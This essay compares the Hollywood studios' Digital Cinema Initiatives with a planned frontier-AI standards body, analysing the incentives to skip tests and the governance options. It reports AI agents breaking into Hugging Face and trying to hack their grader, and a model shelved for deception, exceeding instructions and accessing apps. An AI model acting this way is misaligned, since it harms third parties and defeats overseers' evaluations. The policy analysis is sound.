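# Could rival AI developers write a shared evaluation specification and certify compliance? The precedent of Digital Cinema Initiatives

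## How competing studios came to write one specification

Although they competed for audiences and screens, major Hollywood studios formed a joint venture, Digital Cinema Initiatives, LLC (DCI), in March 2002 to write a single technical specification for digital cinema equipment. They finished the first version in 2005, published a plan for testing equipment against it in 2007, and licensed outside laboratories to carry out the tests. Manufacturers who want to sell to cinemas still treat the specification as a requirement.

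Three AI developers are now attempting something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and its reported tasks include setting standards for testing models before release (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Could several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, agree on one specification for testing those models, and could someone then certify that a given model meets it? The film studios did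 most of the equivalent for digital cinema, but fell short in a few important respects.

### What prints cost

For about a century, films reached cinemas as 35 mm prints, reels of photographic film that laboratories copied and distributors shipped. *Challenges of implementing digital technology in motion picture distribution and exhibition* (Swartz, 2003) estimates that the industry spent about $1 billion a year worldwide making and shipping them. In 2001, one print cost a distributor between $1,500 and $3,000. A wide release needed several thousand prints, and 3,000 of them cost between $4.5 million and $9 million. Audiences usually saw a third-generation copy, which deteriorated with every pass through the projector.

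Digital files promised to remove most of that bill, and theatre owners estimated in 2001 that the studios could save more than $800 million a year. But theatres would have to buy the equipment. A 35 mm projector cost about $30,000 and could last for decades, while a digital one looked likely to cost at least $100,000 and might need an upgrade within a few years. In a resolution of November 2004, the board of the National Association of Theatre Owners (NATO), the American exhibitors' trade body, argued that the studios should pay for the equipment because the change would bring them large savings and theatres large costs (NATO of California/Nevada, *Motion Picture Theatre Companies Adopt United Position on Digital Cinema*, 2004).

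Film also had the advantage that a 35 mm print would play almost anywhere in the world. Digital formats came with no such guarantee. With digital sound, cinemas had already needed different systems for different films. If digital pictures had gone the same way, a studio that backed one format would have reached only the screens equipped for it. To reach other digital screens, it would have had to prepare and store further versions of each film, and it would have gone on paying for prints for exhibitors who preferred to wait. Even the studio with the winning format would have borne some of these costs, because an exhibitor has little reason to spend $100,000 on a machine that may not play next year's releases from the other studios. The industry calls the solution "single inventory", meaning one set of files per film that plays on every make of equipment.

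### From seven founders to five members

Distributors had experimented with showing films digitally since 1999 but had made little progress. The studios' founding announcement, *Seven Major Studios Announce Entity to Develop Technical Standards for Digital Cinema* (2002), counted about 50 cinema-grade digital projection systems against a potential 150,000 screens. The seven were Disney, Fox, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM), Paramount, Sony Pictures, Universal and Warner Bros. They set up the new venture to adopt technical standards that would keep competing formats open and compatible, to set benchmarks for quality, and to consider ways to speed up installation in cinemas.

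The Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers (SMPTE), the industry's standards organisation, had already begun an open digital cinema effort in January 2000, with manufacturers, exhibitors and studios taking part. Only studios belonged to DCI, though they took advice from exhibitors and shared their drafts with SMPTE.

In September 2004 DCI announced that its requirements were complete, but its staff then said that the draft would not be the final one. DCI also ended any significant business planning at that point, according to the theatre owners' resolution, and the question of who would pay for projectors passed to the individual studios. MGM withdrew in May 2005. The remaining six studios approved version 1.0 on 20 July 2005 and announced it a week later. In the press release, reproduced in Audioholics' *Movie Studios Agree on Digital Cinema Format for Films* (2005), DCI's chief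 technology officer, Walt Ordway, spoke of careful planning and unanimous agreement. CDRinfo's *Hollywood Film Studios Agree on Pivotal Digital Standard* (2005) described the process as "three years of bitter wrangling". The two accounts are compatible, and anyone planning a similar body should probably allow for both careful planning and bitter disputes.

Membership lists from this period differ. The July 2005 release names six studios in one paragraph but seven, including MGM, in the standard description at the end. A footnote in the specification resolves the discrepancy by giving the month MGM left. Fox left in March 2019 because of its merger with Disney. The current members are Disney, Paramount, Sony, Universal and Warner Bros.

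DCI published its Compliance Test Plan (CTP) in October 2007, more than two years after the specification. By then cinemas had been installing equipment under the specification for well over a year. DCI had first engaged the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, a German non-profit research organisation, to help write the test procedures, and later brought in the American firm CineCert to finish them, according to the trade notice *DCI Complete Compliance Test Plan for D-Cinema Validation*.

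### Who made, bought and ran the equipment

Three kinds of business had to cooperate before a digital film could reach an audience. Studios owned the films and distributed them to cinemas. Manufacturers built the projectors and the computers, called servers, that store each film, decrypt it and send the picture to the projector. Exhibitors, the companies that run cinemas, chose and operated the equipment.

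One of the first large digital cinema installations involved several firms. The digital cinema company AccessIT Digital Media had partnered with the projector maker Christie to equip 4,000 screens. They had equipped more than 425, in 18 American states, when AccessIT's president, Russ Wintner, wrote the progress report included in Karagosian's *Digital Cinema* (2006). Each screen got a Christie projector, a media player from Doremi, and AccessIT software to manage them. The studios supplied the films but had made none of this hardware.

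Sony Pictures, a DCI member, was an exception because its sister company Sony Electronics already had two projectors on sale that matched the new specification when version 1.0 came out, according to TV Tech's *DCI agreement advances digital cinema*. Sony therefore stood to gain from the rules as a seller, while the other studios had no comparable stake in any make of projector. Ownership was a little less clear-cut because studios helped finance many of the first machines through intermediaries, but exhibitors insisted on choosing the equipment themselves and on owning it once the financing period ended.

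The studios wrote rules for equipment that they did not make and mostly did not own. Their stake was in the films. Cinepedia's *DCI and SMPTE*, a reference page by the consultancy MKPE, observes that nearly half of the specification's 150-odd pages deal with security, as one would expect from studios worried chiefly about piracy. A studio could ask for more protection without redesigning any product of its own, because the cost of meeting a strict requirement fell first on a manufacturer and then on whoever paid for the projector.

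Unlike the film studios, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be writing a specification for their own products, since each trains its own frontier models and sells access to them. Every strict requirement would apply to at least one of the companies that wrote it. The nearest equivalent in cinema would be a specification written by the equipment makers Christie, Doremi and Sony Electronics.

### Specification, standard, test plan and certification

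People in the film business often used these words interchangeably. When version 1.0 appeared, the animation director John Lasseter welcomed it as DCI's "new universal standard", and headline writers used similar wording. The differences are easiest to see by following one requirement through all four.

A specification states what a product must do, precisely enough for someone to test it. In Digital Cinema Initiatives' *Digital Cinema System Specification* (2005), the studios provided for two levels of picture detail, called 2K and 4K after the approximate number of pixels across the image. They required the playback unit of a 2K projector to extract a 2K picture from a 4K file, so a studio could send the same 4K file to every cinema, whichever projector it used. The specification was voluntary, and its opening notice let each member decide independently how far to insist on it.

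A formal standard may cover the same ground as a specification, but it comes from a recognised standards organisation, and other parts of the industry take part and vote. DCI relied on such standards for much of the detail. For example, it set out what information a film package must contain and left the exact layout of the data to SMPTE. SMPTE had 23 digital cinema standards in publication by the end of 2007 (Karagosian, 2008, *Digital Cinema in 2008*), and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had approved 12 of them for worldwide use by mid-2008. A manufacturer of cinema servers had to work from both DCI's specification and the formal standards that supplied much of its detail.

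A test plan sets out how to check whether a product meets the specification. For the 2K rule, it would name the 4K file to load, the equipment to connect, what to look for on the screen and what counts as a failure. DCI's plan ran to about 400 pages, far longer than the specification. In June 2008, eight months after DCI published the plan, Karagosian noted that nobody had yet announced a programme for carrying out the tests.

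Certification is a formal statement, by someone other than the maker, that a product meets a specification. DCI declined to certify products, as Widescreen Review (2006) reported, and left each studio to decide what proof of compliance it wanted.

How much a compliance claim is worth depends a good deal on who did the testing. The maker knows the product best and can test it early and cheaply, but may lose a sale if it fails. SHOOTonline pointed out that manufacturers were already describing their products as "DCI compliant" before any compliance test existed, and von Sychowski (2007), in *DCI’s testing plan clears last hurdle for D-Cinema equipment makers*, called "compliant" a much misused word. Some of the misuse may have been unintentional. Wintner described competitors having to work together on their software because their interpretations of a DCI term conflicted. Two makers can both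 test carefully and report a pass, yet produce machines that do not work together.

Customers can test the equipment instead. Exhibitors wanted complete systems installed in a trial market for a reasonable period before any large roll-out, which would have shown them how the equipment behaved in a working cinema. Customers have every reason to be strict, but few cinema chains have the laboratory needed to examine encryption hardware, and if every buyer runs its own tests, the manufacturer has to repeat the same process for each one.

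Testing by an independent party is meant to avoid both problems. One laboratory with no product to sell examines the equipment once, and everyone else relies on its report. DCI eventually took this route. Digital Cinema Report named CineCert in the United States, Keio University in Japan and the Media Innovation Center in Italy as the first organisations to sign licensing agreements. Although CineCert had no projector to sell, it was not fully independent, because it had helped to write the test plan under contract to DCI.

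### What an AI evaluation is

The AI counterpart of an equipment test is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a computer. The tester builds a small network with no internet connection, adds a machine whose software has a known security flaw, and hides a file on that machine containing a random string of characters. The tester then gives the model a written instruction to find the string, a command line for running programs, and a limit on the computing it may use. Since a model may take a different approach each time, the tester repeats the exercise, say fifty times, and counts the runs in which the model returns the correct string. If it succeeds in twenty of the fifty runs, its score is 40%.

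The score depends on the test setup (the instructions, tools, software and computing budget) as well as on the model. With a program that scans for common flaws, or with ten times the computing budget, the same model might succeed in thirty-five runs out of fifty. A developer who wanted a low score for a dangerous skill could get one by limiting the tools, without changing the model. Projector tests have a milder version of this problem, since a picture looks different in a bright room, so DCI specified the viewing conditions along with the permitted tolerances.

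An evaluation of behaviour works similarly. The tester might give the model an office task, tell it to stay out of a certain folder, and check the computer's log to see whether it obeyed. As with projectors, the developer, a customer or an independent laboratory can run either kind of test. But if one developer reports 40% on a break-in test and a rival reports 60%, nobody can tell which model is better at breaking in until both developers disclose their setups, and the comparison is only straightforward if the setups were the same.

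## Checking that the rivals want the same thing

A joint specification lasts if each member does better by keeping to it than by dropping it. The film studios met this condition fairly easily, since a common format helped each of them whatever films the others made. It is harder for AI developers to meet because they would be specifying tests of their own competing products.

### Why the studios had little reason to cheat

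Economists would call the studios' situation a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. Suppose a studio earns 10 from a release in the same format as its rivals' films, but only 4 from a release in a different format, because fewer cinemas can play it. The studio should therefore use whichever format its rivals use. It may prefer one format, and the studios can argue for years over which to adopt. But once they choose, a studio that switches to another format mostly hurts itself, so the studios don't have to police each other.

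The studios also agreed on what they wanted from digital cinema. Cinepedia's *System Basics* lists the goals as cheaper distribution, better security and the image quality of 35 mm film. In SMPTE (2020), Cathy Huis in 't veld-Esser of the logistics company Gofilex described the studios' dream as a button on their desk that would release a film to every cinema in the world in one common standard. Universal would lose nothing if Disney had such a button, and would probably want one too.

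However, the studios' agreement did not bind anyone else. In Widescreen Review (2019), the consultant Michael Karagosian warned that a restrictive DCI specification for LED cinema screens might lead Chinese manufacturers to ignore it and build for their own market. If Chinese exhibitors adopted those screens, exhibitors in other countries might follow. DCI's members could all want the same thing and still lose the common format if enough manufacturers and exhibitors outside the group preferred another one.

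### Who would play the studios?

AI developers are most literally comparable to the equipment makers, since they build the products under test and have something to lose. But the studios have no counterpart, because no separate group of companies is writing the rules.

Equipment makers can sometimes agree on a specification for their own products. Cinepedia's *Technology FAQs* compares DCI's specification to the one for Blu-ray discs, which electronics companies helped to write for players they would sell. Those companies all gained from a disc that worked in any player. A safety test brings no such gain, because Anthropic's model does not work any better when Google's model has passed the same test.

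Developers look more like studios when they hire outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team might come from an organisation such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, and would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Stan reported that SAFA, the planned standards body, would also set standards for certifying outside auditors.

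If every developer had its own rules on access, confidentiality and the form of the final report, an evaluator would have to negotiate and learn each set. Common terms would save everyone time, much as single inventory saved the studios from preparing several versions of a film. No developer would lose a sale because a rival had signed the same contract. The developers do have a coordination problem on these matters, and a joint body could probably solve it.

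Studios had a stronger reason to want good projectors than AI developers have to want good evaluators. Audiences would see a studio's films on those projectors, whereas a developer pays an evaluator to find faults in its own product and may be better off in the short run if the evaluator misses some. Amodei cites bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's own staff, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, replied that those supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up (Karpf, 2026, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

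Business customers, insurers and governments come closest to being as independent as the studios were, since most of them do not sell frontier models. Each can also withhold something, as the studios could withhold their decryption keys. A hospital group could refuse to buy a model that has no report from an approved laboratory, and an insurer could charge more to cover such a model.

But business customers would find it harder to coordinate than the seven studios did, because there are many of them and they want different things. They would also bear only part of the harm from a serious accident, since much of it could fall on people who never bought the model. An insurer has a more direct stake, but it needs a record of past losses to set a sensible price, and no such record exists for a new kind of accident.

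Governments have the broadest interest in preventing accidents and the most power to act. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) argues that evaluators need enough leverage to make a developer fix a model that fails or keep it off the market. The same article quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who lists further requirements, including measurement standards and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Europe's AI Act already imposes evaluation and reporting duties on the makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

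The US government has been more reluctant, and for now it has mostly left the studios' role to the developers. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. This account comes from 李佳's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

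### When skipping a test pays

An example shows why that might not work. Two developers each have a new model ready, and each can either run a strict safety test or skip it. Skipping the test gets the model to market sooner and takes g in profit from the rival. It also adds a probability p of an accident that would cost each developer L in lost customers, lawsuits and new restrictions.

Skipping therefore gains a developer g and costs it pL on average. Whatever the rival does, skipping pays when g is greater than pL.

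Suppose g is 10 and L is 300, both in millions of dollars, and p is 2%. The expected cost of skipping is 2% of 300, or 6, so a developer who skips gains 4 overall. The rival reasons the same way and skips too. Their gains of 10 then cancel out, but each developer faces the added risk from both models, at an expected cost of 12. If L is 600, the expected cost of skipping rises to 12, more than the gain of 10, so complying is better whatever the rival does. The table shows one developer's result in each case, compared with both running the test.

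| This developer | Its rival | Result if L = 300 | Result if L = 600 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Complies | Complies | 0 | 0 |
| Skips | Complies | +4 | −2 |
| Complies | Skips | −16 | −22 |
| Skips | Skips | −12 | −24 |

When L is 300, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by skipping the test, but both would be better off if neither skipped it. Each counts only its own expected loss of 6, although skipping also adds 6 to its rival's expected loss from accidents. A binding agreement would help both. When L is 600, they would run the test without an agreement, provided they knew which test to run. So a joint specification has the most to offer when L is 300, which is also when its members are most tempted to break it.

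When L is 300, a penalty of more than 4 for skipping would change the result. Repetition could also help. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each runs the test only as long as the other has never skipped it. A developer that skips now gains 4 but loses 12 on every later model. It will keep testing if it values each later model at least a quarter as much as the one before. This works only if each developer can find out whether the other skipped the test. That is a good reason to have independent testing even when the tester can't punish anyone.

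The example depends on several assumptions that may not hold in practice:

- Both developers agree on the risk. Suppose L is 600 but one developer thinks p is only 1%. It expects skipping to cost 6 and gain 10, so it skips. Its rival still believes the figure is 2% and runs the test, and by its own estimate it ends up 22 worse off.
- The test works. Here p is the risk that the test would have removed. If a weaker test removes only half as much, p falls to 1%, and skipping pays again even with L at 600.
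- One developer's gain is exactly the other's loss. In practice, testing might delay sales for both. Or customers might avoid untested models, in which case g could be small or even negative.
- An accident costs both developers the same. A careful rival might instead pick up customers from the company that had the accident. The example also leaves out harm to the public, so it understates the case for testing.
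- There are only two developers. With four, one that could take 10 from each of its three rivals would gain 30, and L would have to exceed 1,500 before complying was the better choice.

### The case for a shared interest

During a safety test in the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei describes agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

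If a worse accident happened at one company, governments and customers might well turn against the others too. This is what it means in the worked example for L to fall on both developers. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, since 李佳 reports that it added to the urgency behind SAFA, but it did little visible damage to OpenAI's competitors. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to go public after two consecutive profitable quarters. The argument for a large shared loss depends mainly on accidents that have not happened yet. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

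Fear of harsh regulation could also bring developers together. Felstead accepts that they may have a profit motive for safety if they expect costly regulatory action, although he thinks competition may distort the calculation. A credible threat of strict rules after an accident would raise L for every developer. The voluntary accord and the stalled executive order suggest that this threat was fairly weak in the United States in September 2026. It may be stronger in Europe.

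The developers have called for common standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing one before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI suggested that rivals, including several Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators.

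We would expect a developer caught in the prisoner's dilemma to support a law that binds everyone. Amodei comes close to saying this when he argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. In terms of the example, nobody would lose g to a rival, because nobody would skip.

Amodei also thinks that companies can gain an advantage by being careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If the staff and customers won by testing were worth more than 4 to a developer, it would run the test even with L at 300. But the evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he accepts that the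 race to the bottom is very real.

### The case against

Competition gives AI developers a reason not to cooperate on safety. Felstead quotes an earlier paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which everyone would gain from cooperation but each believes it would do better by defecting. Public commitments to safety do not remove the incentive to win market share. Karpf similarly points out that Anthropic's concerns about AI have not led it to delay its share sale. Amodei answers that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But a company that makes some sacrifices may still refuse a larger one.

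Developers also disagree about the size of the risk. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, estimated the risk at above 10% within ten years (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have publicly questioned new AI regulation, though their opposition may reflect commercial interests as much as a low estimate of the danger. Hubinger's figure also differs from p, which is only the additional risk from skipping one test. But a developer who thinks the danger is remote has less reason to accept a delay, even if everyone uses the same test.

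Developers might also favour a test because it burdens their rivals, which economists call "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a new test costs developer A 2 units and delays developer B's model long enough to lose B 8 units in sales. If half of those sales go to A, A gains 2 units overall, even if the test prevents no accidents. A would then have reason to call for stricter testing whatever it believed about the danger.

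This can happen even if no rule names a competitor. A fixed fee of $5 million per model would matter little to a company with billions in revenue but could stop a small one from releasing anything. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would find it hard to meet a requirement to monitor every user or to be able to withdraw the model after release. Some such rules could also be sensible safety measures, so the burden alone does not prove that a rule is anticompetitive. It would help to know whether the company proposing a rule would have to change anything to meet it.

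Critics already suspect something of the kind. 李佳 reports fears in the industry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for open-source developers in particular to help set standards. Trent writes that the word "frontier" works like a moat around the leading companies. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. So far these are arguments about motive. SAFA has not issued any rules, so nobody can yet show that one harms a competitor.

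Meta and many open-source developers would reportedly fall outside the first round of SAFA's evaluations. This eases the worry about burdening them, but a company outside the scheme could skip the tests and take business from those inside it. Extending the scheme to everyone would solve that problem but revive the complaint about barriers to entry. DCI had less trouble with outsiders, because a film distributor outside the group gained little by avoiding a format that cinemas had already installed.

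### OpenAI holds back a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for further directions. OpenAI concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

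OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is real evidence of restraint, and no joint body required it. People expected the model to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially in carrying out tasks without human help, as Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. By cancelling it, OpenAI gave up whatever business a better product would have won that autumn.

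It is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so its customers already had new models. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions may also be a poor product as well as a dangerous one. In the worked example, OpenAI's choice would fit a small g just as well as a large pL.

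The decision also came when AI safety was getting a great deal of public attention, less than two weeks after OpenAI had confirmed the talks on a standards body. OpenAI might have decided differently if there had been less attention, or if a rival had been about to launch a better model. And since the standard was OpenAI's own, a competitor could have released a model with the same faults without breaking any shared rule.

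## Setting up the body: members, votes and money

The film studios set up a company, DCI, to adopt the shared specification and pay for the work. DCI was a limited liability company, and the studios were its only owners. The owners of such a company agree among themselves how to vote and how much to contribute. The studios' representatives formed a Member Representatives Committee, which approved version 1.0 of the specification in July 2005. DCI also had its own technical staff, including Walt Ordway, who announced that the agreement was unanimous.

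Unanimity may have been a formal rule or just the way things turned out. Either way, the studios could hardly have managed without it, because the specification did not bind them. A studio that lost a vote on encryption, for example, could have kept distributing films on its own terms, and the others would have lost the single inventory they wanted. A studio could also leave, as MGM did two months before the approval, and the other six continued without it.

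### A say without a vote

The rest of the film business had to find other ways to influence the specification. Besides giving advice, exhibitors published their own system requirements in February 2006, seven months after version 1.0. DCI had no duty to adopt them, but exhibitors chose the equipment, so a manufacturer that met only the studios' requirements might lose a sale.

Manufacturers could argue their case in SMPTE, whose committees settled much of the detail that DCI left open. Cinematographers had less commercial power but considerable authority on how a film should look, and the American Society of Cinematographers worked with DCI on test footage in 2004. Independent distributors were probably in the weakest position, because they needed the same screens as the big studios but had no vote on the specification and no equipment purchases to withhold. Still, they could use the common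 format once it existed, and equipment makers bore most of the cost of complying.

A small AI developer outside a standards body would be worse off than a small film distributor was. It could use the shared tests, but it might also have to pass them under rules its largest competitors wrote.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already had a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. It has published technical reports on testing and risk management and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

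None of this is a specification that a laboratory could apply to every member's models. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's belonged to the forum by April 2026. It still had no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, Thomas notes, and members could ignore recommendations they disliked.

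李佳 reports that the companies planning SAFA want a stronger organisation that could take a direct part in testing. In the same article, a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding a new body.

### From a federal regulator to a private one

The idea behind SAFA began as a plan for a body under government supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body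 would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for large amounts of computing.

Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", regardless of the developer's country or whether the model was released openly. Models below the thresholds, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Frontier Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of sale in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

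The proposal followed two government interventions. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. A standing body with published procedures would at least tell developers in advance what they had to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

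Hassabis's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk also praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis agreed on the outline. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and they wanted a body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it considered too dangerous.

By September the federal part of the plan had stalled. Stan reports that the draft executive order had too little support inside the administration and that people at Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went on without the government, and the plan changed from a public-private regulator to a private association.

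### What is known about SAFA

Besides standards for testing models and certifying auditors, the three companies want SAFA to write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that SAFA would also turn the promises each company has already made into specific standards of practice. This could be one of its more useful jobs, because an auditor can't check a promise to test a model "thoroughly" before release unless a rule names the tests and the date by which the developer must finish them.

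By late September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

But the group had discussed names for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李佳 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were also on the list. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, but the group had not contacted everyone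 on the list.

A well-known chief executive from outside the companies could make SAFA more credible. The mix of Republican and Democratic appointees suggests that the founders want it to survive a change of government. The scientific advisers would need clear rules on conflicts of interest. METR might apply to SAFA for certification as an auditor while its founder was advising SAFA on the criteria, and Christiano would advise on standards for OpenAI's models while serving on the board of OpenAI's foundation. SAFA could probably not avoid all such conflicts, because few people know enough about frontier models to do these jobs and most of them have worked with at least one of the developers. It could still require advisers to stay out of decisions where they have a conflict.

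Membership was also unsettled. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and the open-weight developers left out of the first round could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Hassabis had wanted his framework to cover both open and closed models and had reserved board seats for open-source representatives. None of the reports on SAFA mentions such seats.

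As of early December 2026, close to the hoped-for launch date, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or a list of members.

### Who signs with whom

A different group of companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

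| Company | FMF member | Planning SAFA | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all three columns. Google's absence from the Paris Call is unlikely to reflect opposition to outside testing, since Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, had proposed a stricter scheme four months earlier. Microsoft helped found the FMF, and its chief executive praised Hassabis's plan, but it is not among the three companies planning SAFA. A developer's support for one joint effort therefore does not reliably predict whether it will join the next. The Paris Call also committed its signatories to little.

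### Borrowing from FINRA

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules under a government agency, in this case the SEC. A 1934 law let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and a later law extended the same approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" (Frazier, 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*). Self-regulation did not always work as well as Congress had hoped, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules.

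Today a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 members and a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees. It can inspect a member, fine it, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA also needs the SEC's approval for its rules. As Thomas explains, a minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change has to go through public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. A similar arrangement could suit AI evaluations, with a standards body replacing a worn-out test question at once but waiting for comments before changing the score at which a model fails.

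| | DCI | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in law | None | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Studios that chose to join | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Board | Representatives of the studios | Majority independent of the industry | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | None | The SEC | None planned |
| Source of money | The studios | Fees from the industry | Not announced |

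SAFA as planned has more in common with DCI than with FINRA, which its founders cite as the model. It would be a private body started by a few large companies, with no legal mandate and no agency overseeing it. FINRA can discipline brokers because they can't simply resign and carry on trading, but a developer could leave SAFA and go on selling its models unless a law or contract prevented it.

DCI managed without legal powers because its members controlled the films that every cinema needed. SAFA's founders control models that many businesses now depend on, but SAFA would be testing those same models. The founders would need customers or cloud providers to insist on the standards if they were to copy DCI, or Congress to pass a law if they were to copy FINRA.

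### Paying for one's own examiner

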